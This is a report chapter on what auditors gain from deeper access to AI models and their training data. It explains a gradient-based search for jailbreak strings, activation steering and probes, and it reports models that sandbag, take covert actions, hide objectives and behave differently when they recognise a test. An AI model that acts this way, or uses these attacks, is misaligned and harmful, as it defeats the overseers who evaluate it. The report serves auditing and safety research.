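*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, the source of this report's terms for access, contains the best-known argument for giving auditors more than an API. Casper and colleagues begin by noting that there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. Testing some of them can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions it can't rule out others. Testers have to guess which prompts matter, and a developer who learns their guesses can correct the model's answers to those prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

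Black-box testers can't separate a product's filters from its model. They also can't rely on the model's own explanation of an answer, because such explanations often don't match the process that produced the answer.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the alternative with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers. Through an API, the auditor can only compare example answers. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model probably hasn't kept that information and so can't act on it. This would be better evidence than any number of matching answers, provided the classifier was good enough, since a simple one could miss information that the model stores in a complicated form.

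Their conclusion is milder than the title. They write that deeper access allows much more scrutiny and is "necessary but not sufficient" for rigour, and that auditors should always state what access they had. But they were reviewing earlier research on individual techniques, and did not run an experiment in which auditors with different access examined the same model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box testing works on any model, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice, whereas a tester who studies only the weights may find a fault that the product's filters would block. But the results reflect that behavior only for the prompts tried, and only if the model responds to testers as it does to customers.

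### Searching for failures with gradients

Suppose a tester wants to know whether adding some string of tokens to a dangerous request would make the model start its answer with "Sure, here is how". The tester defines a loss that falls as this opening becomes more likely:

*L* = −log *P*(opening | request + added string)

If the string has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000, there are about a million ways to change a single token. A black-box tester would have to try them one at a time, often without seeing the probabilities. A tester with the weights can narrow the search:

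1. Calculate the gradient *g* of the loss at each position in the string. It shows how the loss would respond to a small change in the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
2. Estimate the effect of every possible replacement as Δ*L* ≈ *g* · (*e*(new) − *e*(old)), where *e* is the embedding.
3. Run the model on the few hundred most promising replacements and keep the best.
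4. Repeat until the model gives the opening or the budget runs out.

Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let *g* = (2, −1) and *e*(old) = (0.5, 0.2). A replacement at (0.1, 0.6) has an estimated effect of 2 × (−0.4) − 1 × 0.4 = −1.2, which would make the opening about e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as likely. A replacement at (0.7, 0.1) has an estimated effect of +0.5, so the tester skips it. The tester needs the third step because the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change.

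The strings found this way often look like gibberish, so a person writing jailbreaks by hand is unlikely to think of them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that handwritten jailbreaks are among the most effective attacks on language models, but the two methods find different failures and work well together.

API users can also try attack strings that were optimised on an open-weight model. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. If such a string fails, though, the tester learns little, because a string optimised on the proprietary model itself might have worked.

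A tester with the weights can search for a change in the activations that makes the model fail, without changing the prompt. This is easier than searching for a prompt because activations, unlike tokens, can change by tiny amounts. A model that withstands such attacks offers stronger assurance than one that has only withstood prompts. If the model fails, the tester still has to work out whether any real prompt could produce those activations.

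### Training, reading and steering a model

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a model doesn't normally show. The worrying case is sandbagging, in which a model conceals its capabilities during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used very little training to look for it in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute. They took one question the model struggled with and a correct solution from a stronger model, Claude Opus. They trained the model on that example many times, tested it after each pass and kept the best score. One example can't teach a model much about a subject like chemistry, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. But the best of several scores is partly luck, so a tester should repeat the process with a trusted model to see how much improvement to expect without sandbagging.

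The simplest probes are linear classifiers of a model's activations:

score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Taylor and colleagues told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, then gave it true or false statements. They trained the probe to tell the two conditions apart, ran it on each model's test answers, and averaged its scores over the tokens.

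Suppose *w* = (1, −2) and *b* = 0. Activations of (3, 1) score 1, and activations of (3, −1) score 5. Whether 5 is suspicious depends on the scores the model's activations get in ordinary conversation. If those average 4, a score of 5 gives little reason for suspicion.

Steering changes the activations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built one of their steering tools by recording activations for pairs of honest and dishonest responses and subtracting one from the other. The difference is a direction *v*, which they added at every token in one of the model's layers:

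*a*(steered) = *a* + α*v*

α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative value suppresses the concept. Steering can provide evidence that a pattern causes a behaviour, whereas a probe shows only that the two occur together. But pushing activations far enough in any direction will disturb a model, so a careful tester also tries random directions of the same size to check that the effect comes from the chosen direction.

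### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour, is a serious problem for black-box audits. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), lists several recent models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, that speculated in their written reasoning about being tested.

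The most direct evidence comes from an earlier project by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information.

| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed remarks about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Inserted remarks about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

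Opposite edits moved the rate in opposite directions, which is good evidence that these remarks influenced o3's behaviour in the tests. The scenarios were designed to bring out covert behaviour, so 24% is not an estimate of how often o3 acts covertly for ordinary users. Editing could also have had side effects, because the model had to continue from reasoning it hadn't written. Even with the remarks inserted, o3 acted covertly in 18.6% of cases, so suspecting a test was far from enough to stop it.

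Apollo Research doesn't give the number of runs behind these percentages. With 1,000 independent runs per condition, both changes would be much larger than chance would likely produce, but with 100, the second change would be only about one standard error.

The experiment also didn't require reading the weights. The researchers needed to see and rewrite the model's reasoning, which a developer could allow through an interface. Most proprietary services don't allow this, but anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can do it.

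Awareness that never appears in the text is harder to detect. Anthropic looked for it in Claude Mythos Preview with probes and with a tool that puts activations into words. It found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. A later Anthropic study, using another tool of this kind, found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model had said nothing about it.

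These figures are weaker evidence than the o3 experiment because nobody has an independent record of when a model is aware of a test. Suppose Mythos Preview was aware only in the 0.8% of cases where it said so. A tool that wrongly flagged 5.7% of the rest would still have flagged about 6.5% of all cases. Interpreting the internal measures therefore requires knowing their false-alarm rate, which is hard to establish without such a record.

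Steering provides a partial check on what probes find. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. This suggests that the representations affect behaviour, which makes it less likely that the probes were picking up noise.

The figures support the claim that a low rate of covert actions measured through an API may understate the true rate, and that a tester who can't see or edit the model's reasoning has little way to estimate by how much. Apollo Research concludes more broadly that evaluators must assume awareness of being tested is always present and materially affects every black-box result. I think that is too broad, because awareness matters less in a test of ability unless the model has some reason to hold back. Apollo Research also tests models for the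 leading AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

### An auditing game that the auditors lost

Researchers can test whether deeper access helps in practice by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In Taylor and colleagues' game, a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password. A blue team, which had the weights of all five models throughout, had to identify those two. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models.

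The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
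| Yew | Harmless copy of a small trusted model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Guessing by coin toss would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Its estimates may overstate its confidence, because the rules required an estimate of at least 90% on every sandbagging model for a win.

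Cedar's underperformance was hard to detect because the red team had trained it to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, which made its mistakes look genuine. Oak's password was a two-space indent in the instructions describing its tools. It performed at full ability with that indent and underperformed with the usual four spaces.

In the first phase, the probes pointed to Cedar more clearly than any black-box method did, but the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on this. It had some reason for caution. The double negatives set off false alarms in Baobab, as the red team had intended. Maple's scores also looked high at first, but the difference disappeared when a later analysis used a larger and more varied baseline of ordinary conversations.

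Training on one example was much more convincing. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tasks, and the team changed its mind. Later analysis showed the same method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, but the team ran out of time before trying it. The method also raised some harmless models' scores. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a way to remove sandbagging before a test, even where it can't show whether a model was sandbagging.

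Other kinds of training worked less well. Teaching the models to stop refusing requests didn't improve either sandbagger's performance. Training Cedar on one task revealed its ability on others, but this didn't work for Oak, which was hiding only one skill.

A real tester of an open-weight model could use the lineage tests described earlier to work out which public model it came from. Taylor and colleagues banned the blue team from doing this in the game, to rule out comparisons with the original models. A tester free to trace the suspects could have linked Cedar to Llama 3.3 70B and noticed that it scored far worse than the original. The researchers also warn that ten models, counting those in a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate success rates reliably. They add that models with a planted password may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own.

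### When prompts beat interpretability tools

Human auditors have done better elsewhere. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to secretly exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found this hidden objective. But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. The exercise also had no harmless decoys like Baobab, so it didn't test whether the teams would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

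*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with a program that can repeat the audit as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, so each behaviour appeared in four versions. The program, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each version 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit it questioned the model and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

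| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and imitation of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are text completion, imitating the user and prefilling, none of which requires reading activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat markup. Imitating the user means having the model write the user's next message, and prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply for it. For each tool, a second model wrote a varied set of prompts. Without that help, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

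Steering towards honesty made the investigator worse because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions. The five white-box tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on the models with stronger training against confessing.

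Results for individual behaviours were just as uneven. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. Ordinary chat revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, revealed it in 8, and a tool that describes activations in words revealed it in 14. Two of the prompt-based tools revealed it in 15. Another group gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped expose this, but having the models write the user's messages did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because they kept writing as people who claimed to work at Anthropic.

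An investigator can also fail to understand the right evidence when a tool finds it. One behaviour was writing code that handled only the specific cases in a test. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator, Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human expert or a better model might have made the connection.

These results are evidence that reading activations isn't always worth the trouble, but they don't show that ordinary API access is enough. Many chat services add the markup themselves, so their customers can't use text completion or imitate the user, while anyone who has downloaded the weights can do both. White-box tools may also look worse here because the investigator had no original model for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study in which comparing activations before and after fine-tuning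 identified its subject significantly more accurately than prompting did.

### What a download does not provide

Hardware is an obstacle with the largest models. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, enough to fill 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ordinary fine-tuning also stores gradients and running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight, or around 200 such processors. At $3 per processor-hour, running the model would cost $75 an hour and fully fine-tuning it would cost $600 an hour. Training a small adapter is much cheaper, but the tester still has to load the whole model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained adapters for their 70-billion-weight models. Quantising the trillion-weight model to 4 bits would cut the 2 terabytes to 500 gigabytes but also alter the model slightly.

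Interpretability tools don't come with the weights either. Researchers have to train sparse autoencoders for each model, and the blue team in the sandbagging game decided against this because of the time it would take. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders afterwards only because the company Goodfire had already published a set for Llama 3.3 70B. Even on the unmodified Llama, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, though the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

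Few people have the skills for this work, and those who do need time. Casper and colleagues point out that choosing good fine-tuning settings can take weeks or months, a delay outsiders could avoid if the developer shared its code. The blue team ran out of time even though its members were specialists who had prepared their methods in advance.

A tester also cannot learn from the weights what filters or standing instructions, if any, the developer's own hosted service uses. The tester can examine that service only through its API, as with any proprietary product.

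### Giving outsiders deeper access without publishing weights

A proprietary developer can let auditors use many of the same techniques while keeping the weights on its own servers. For example, a restricted interface can run the auditor's analysis and return only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it. The auditor could also write and debug a test on a mock model, then submit it for the developer to run on the real one.

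Deciding which results are safe to return is hard, because activations can reveal the weights to an auditor who has no direct access to them. Part of a layer multiplies its incoming activations *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. If an auditor can see both *x* and *y*, each token provides another pair. When *x* contains 8,000 numbers, 8,000 suitably varied tokens, about the length of a long article, are enough to solve for *W* exactly. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests, with a process for settling disputes.

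Another option is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors can work with the full model but can't take it away. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit sites. Contracts and penalties for disclosure add protection, as in financial auditing, but they are a weak defence alone. Hurel and colleagues note that Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

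Their report for RUSI includes an access–risk matrix, which rates how much each kind of access contributes to different security risks. These are some of the ratings for access to the model itself:

| Access | Theft of the model | Harmful changes to the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
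| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, and they count fine-tuning as part of it. But fine-tuning also helped the blue team more than anything else did. Fine-tuning an isolated copy reduces this conflict because changes to that copy can't reach customers, and it is one of the protections they recommend.

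Google funded the project, and staff from frontier AI companies took part in its workshops. The matrix covers only the risks of access to closed models, so it can't show whether what an auditor might learn would justify those risks. Hurel and colleagues, who drew on published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts, describe the ratings as indicative.

They also recommend time limits, with credentials that expire automatically so that nobody can misuse an old account. A limit that is too short will weaken the audit. For example, the blue team would probably have caught Oak with a few more hours. They recommend logging the auditor's sessions too, which lets the developer see exactly which tests the auditor ran.

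Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators had, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. If Anthropic suppresses evaluation awareness in its internal tests, outsiders should be able to do so too. This rule is practical because the developer has already built the tools. But it gives outsiders nothing when a developer has done no such tests, and it could discourage a developer from starting. Even when outsiders get access, anyone who wants to repeat their tests needs the developer's permission, which wouldn't be necessary with a downloaded model.

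## What do training data and training records add?

An auditor who has a model's weights can study what the model does, but usually cannot see what the developer trained it on. Without the training data, it is hard to establish whether the model was trained on the test questions, where a behaviour came from, which sources an attacker could have poisoned, or whether the developer applied the filters it describes. Researchers have investigated all of this for fully open models and found faults that the developers missed.

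One of the most complete examples is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that includes the final weights, all the intermediate checkpoints, the training logs and the code. Ai2 published the training data in two forms. The "pool" for the first stage of training contains 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, and the "mix" contains the roughly 6 trillion tokens Ai2 selected for training. Testers need the mix because it omits some of the pool's documents and repeats others.

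An outsider could, in principle, check the whole account by training the model again. Ettinger and colleagues put the training time for the larger model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Outsiders instead search the data for particular things.

### Searching for the test questions

Contamination means that training data contains questions or answers from a test. The usual check looks for overlapping word sequences. The tester breaks each question into every run of *n* consecutive words, often 13, and calculates

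overlap = (runs that appear in the training data) / (all runs in the question)

A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 consecutive words. If 14 of them appear in the training data, the overlap is 50%. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the threshold. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) needed texts absent from the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, so they rejected any with an overlap of 20% or more. An earlier benchmark used a threshold of 80%, which would not have rejected this question.

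The check is easy to defeat, even by accident. If somebody replaces the 10th, 20th and 30th words of the question with synonyms, no run of 13 words matches the original and the overlap falls to zero. Translating the question into French has the same effect.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data for "semantic duplicates", texts that set the same task as a test question in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They converted 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data into embeddings, which represent each text's meaning, and had a language model judge the closest matches to each test question. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems they took from CodeForces. The best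 standard method of removing contamination caught only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The 76% figure for CodeForces is less reliable than the 100% figure for MBPP. In a hand-checked sample, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, so 100 candidates per problem could easily include a false match. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. For MBPP, about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, far more than such errors could explain. A more cautious estimate for CodeForces is 28%, the share of problems whose single closest match was a duplicate.

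Spiesberger and colleagues also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in data that Ai2 had used for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards good answers. Ai2, which reports ZebraLogic scores, had tried to keep test questions out of its data and has since fixed the error. The researchers warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because outsiders can't search the data of most of its rivals. Penalising Ai2 for this would give other developers a reason to keep their data private.

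Overlap checks can also flag text by mistake. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a fully open Swiss model family, lists how many examples the developers removed from each fine-tuning dataset. They removed 17.4% of one multilingual set, or about 60,000 examples, and attribute most of that to false positives. They removed 47 of about 219,000 examples from another multilingual set.

### How much overlap changes a score

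Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 200 of them overlap with a model's training data. The model gets 80% of those right and 60% of the other 800, so its headline score is (160 + 480)/1,000 = 64%. That is 4 points above its score on the clean questions. In general,

headline score − clean score = (share of questions that overlap) × (gap between the two groups)

which here is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

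But the overlapping questions may simply be easier. People tend to copy and discuss well-known problems, and a model can learn to solve those from other pages. A control model that never trained on the overlapping text helps to separate the two explanations:

| Questions | Number | Model tested | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the training data | 200 | 80% | 75% |
| No overlap found | 800 | 60% | 58% |

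The control model also scores 17 points higher on the overlapping questions than on the others. If that gap reflects how much easier the overlapping questions are, exposure explains only 3 points of the tested model's 20-point gap, and it inflated the headline score by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points.

This problem arose with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French-English models, estimates that 24% of MMLU's questions appear exactly in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in its data than on the rest, which put its overall score about 1.5 points above its score on the rest. But Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also did better on the questions found in OLMo 2's data, and its gap in the humanities was larger than OLMo 2's, at 14.2 points compared with 11.0. Either those questions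 are easier or Meta trained on them too, and outsiders can't tell which because Meta hasn't published its training data. The first OLMo would be a better control because its data contained few of the questions.

Dropping the overlapping questions may not give a clean score either. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by reworded questions from half of MuSR, a reasoning test. On the other half of MuSR, the contaminated models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the clean ones. If the same happened in the invented example, the 60% score on clean questions would also be too high.

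The size of this effect is uncertain. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the clean version got worse late in training, though the two Qwen models didn't have this problem. The researchers also based their duplication rate, 4 per 10,000 examples for each question, on MBPP, whose simple exercises probably have more duplicates than questions in most tests. They recommend reporting a second test from the same field alongside the main one, because a model that improves on only one may have learned that test's style of question.

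### Inferring membership without the data

When the data is private, testers can try membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to judge whether it trained on a particular text. Most methods rely on models predicting text better when they have trained on it. One of the simplest, Zlib, divides the model's total loss on a text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) by the text's compressed size, so that repetitive text isn't mistaken for training data merely because it is easy to predict.

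Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data. They ran the methods on OLMo 2 and checked the results against its actual training data. They matched the texts from inside and outside that data by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. The best methods, including Zlib, had an average AUC (the same measure as the AUROC used earlier for probes) of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect.

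Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but many of them compared old texts with texts written after the model's training, so a method could do well by recognising the age of the text. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUCs of the methods they retested changed by as much as 0.42.

Putting more effort into membership inference helps only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models to compare how models behave when trained with and without each text. Even with 128 reference models per attack, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, and it was only 0.55 for a model with a billion weights. Training a small model on half the data twice raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74, so repeated texts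 are easier to detect.

It is also not always clear what counts as membership in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target", because a text outside the training data may share long passages with one inside it.

A tester can more easily tell whether a model trained on a whole test than on a single question, because weak evidence from many questions adds up. If a method's scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.68 means that the average scores for questions the model trained on and for new questions differ by about 0.66 standard deviations. With 200 suspect questions and 200 comparable new ones, the standard error of that difference is about 0.1 standard deviations, so the gap would be more than six standard errors. The effects of any other difference between the groups also add up,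 so the new questions have to match the suspect ones closely.

*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) pools results in this way, using answers that a model gives when it can't write out its reasoning. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 had both trained on part of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the method detected this using 700 of the problems. For OLMo 2, the confidence level ranged from 88% to over 99%, depending on the measure.

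### Tracing an answer to its source

With the full data, a tester can also work backwards from an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that does this for three OLMo models. For the largest, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens:

1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those made up of the most improbable combinations of tokens, which tend to be long and unusual.
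3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and ranks the documents by how well they match the whole conversation.

The search is fast because the tool's index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary, and about 42 successive halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions to one. An average answer takes 4.5 seconds.

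In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found a line of the model's calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data. The match is a clue to how the model learned the step, but it doesn't prove that the model copied it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true.

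OLMoTrace also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code whose variables the researchers had renamed. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival tool on a measure of how high each tool ranked the true source.

The same kind of search can help investigate poisoning. If a scanner flags an odd phrase as a possible trigger, a tester can look it up in the training data and read the documents around it. If a website is found to have published poisoned pages, anyone can check whether the developer collected them. But the tester needs something to look for. The 250 poisoned documents that sufficed in the experiments described earlier would be about one in 13 million of the documents in OLMo 2's training data, and a random sample of a million documents would have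 only an 8% chance of including any of them.

A tester with the training data can also check a developer's claims about filtering, for example by searching for hazardous biology that the developer says it removed. Without the data, the tester must rely on the developer's description, and Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit even the amount of data filtered.

### Following a model through training

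Intermediate checkpoints help a tester find out when a model acquired a behaviour. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2. After a billion tokens of training, the model produced strings of common words with little grammar, but after 3 billion it could write "It is not enough to take a walk".

A safety tester can use checkpoints to find when a worrying behaviour began. Suppose a developer has published 1,000 checkpoints and the behaviour, once it appears, doesn't go away. The tester tries the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. About ten tests are enough to find the two neighbouring checkpoints between which the behaviour appeared. If the training order is also public, the tester then has to search only the data used between those two checkpoints,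 about a thousandth of the total.

Checkpoints also let a tester check whether suspicious documents caused a behaviour. The tester can return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and repeat the next stretch of training twice, once with the documents and once without them. If the behaviour appears only when the documents are included, that is much stronger evidence that they caused it than a matching phrase in the data. Repeating one stretch also takes far less compute than training the whole model again.

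### What publication costs

OLMo 2's training data is public, but one person reading 250 tokens a minute would need about 35,000 years to get through it. Everyone therefore has to rely on automated searches, and Ai2's own searches missed the ZebraLogic puzzles.

The data may also contain personal details and copyrighted work, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes both easier to find. A developer that publishes its data gives people who might sue it a searchable record. That risk deters publication, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit over its training data.

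Attackers can study the sources too. OLMo 2's documentation shows that code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, needed at least two "stars" from users to be included. An attacker with two spare accounts could supply those. Defenders can see the same weakness and ask for a stricter rule, but it would protect only the next model.

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, because other developers may collect them from the web or reuse a published dataset that already contains them. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest tests that keep adding new questions, which are harder to contaminate but make it harder to compare scores from different years.

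### Confidential inspection

A developer can avoid many of these drawbacks by letting selected outsiders examine its records in private. A narrow check for contamination could work without either side showing the other its texts. The tester would hash every 13-word run in a set of private questions and send only the hashes. The developer would then hash its training data in the same way and report any matches. The check would miss paraphrases, and the tester would have to trust that the developer had searched all of its data.

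Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July, proposes something much broader. Outside assessors would study how a model changed during post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a finished assistant. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A model might do this clumsily halfway through training and have learned to hide it by the end, in which case a test of the final version would come too late. Apollo Research describes three kinds of assessment:

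| Assessment | What outsiders examine | How the developer protects its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Earlier versions of the model and their written reasoning | It runs the tests on its own machines and limits how much data can leave |
| Data inspection | Fine-tuning data, reinforcement-learning tasks and the model's attempts at them | It starts with an old training run or a small slice of a current one |
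| Process review | A log of the problems staff noticed and what they did about them | It removes sensitive details from the log |

In the most private form of data inspection, the assessor writes instructions for a language model that grades each example, perhaps for signs that the model under test was gaming its training. The developer runs the grader and returns the scores, so the assessor never sees the data. Apollo expects that assessors would still need to see some raw examples to write good instructions.

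Process reviews address a problem that might not be visible even in the complete training data. Suppose a developer notices its model reasoning about how to deceive a grader, and adds training examples with more honest-looking reasoning. This may be a sensible repair, but after 20 such repairs the developer may have trained the model to *look* honest. Clean reasoning in the final version would then be weaker evidence that the model is honest.

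Apollo expects the assessments not to delay releases, because outsiders could do them while training continues. The case for them is still speculative, since Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training and says nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. Apollo would again benefit from its own proposal, because it plans to carry out such assessments. Because the assessments would cover post-training, they would not reveal whether a developer had collected poisoned web pages at the start.

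Apollo also says that developers won't share sensitive records until assessors have proven methods, but assessors can't develop those methods without the records. Assessors could partly get around this by practising on fully open models such as Olmo 3, whose checkpoints, data and logs they can use without asking anyone. They would still need to show that the methods work on much larger models.

### Do developers who publish weights also disclose their data?

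Developers mostly don't disclose their training data and training records, if the largest open-weight developers are a guide. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and the average score was about 41. The figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from the paper's averages for larger groups.

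| Companies | Flagship model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Open-weight | 81 |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | Open-weight | 30 |
| Writer | Proprietary | About 73 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI | Proprietary | About 40 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | Proprietary | 15 |

The five open-weight developers average about 50 and the eight proprietary ones about 35, but this is weak evidence that developers who release their weights are also more open about everything else. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and without it the open-weight average falls to about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more widely used than IBM's, disclosed less on average than the four big proprietary companies.

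Effort explains part of the difference. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index tended to score higher, and the researchers had to compile the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves. Meta submitted a report, but its score still fell by 29 points in a year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the new edition made several questions stricter, which may account for some of the general fall from an average of 58 in 2024.

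The total is also only a rough guide to openness about data, because only 20 of the 100 questions cover it. Wan and colleagues list training data among the subjects companies disclose least about. The public summaries that some laws now require would only partly help, because nobody can search a summary for a test question. None of the 13 companies, open-weight or proprietary, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't work out how much any contamination raised the benchmark scores.

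## Who is responsible for testing an open model?

Nobody has full responsibility for an open-weight model once its developer has published it. The developer knows how it trained the model but can't see what people do with their copies. The companies that modify, host and sell the model know more about its use but less about its training. The EU has gone furthest in giving these organisations legal duties, but most modifications fall below the threshold for its rules on model providers.

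### From developer to user

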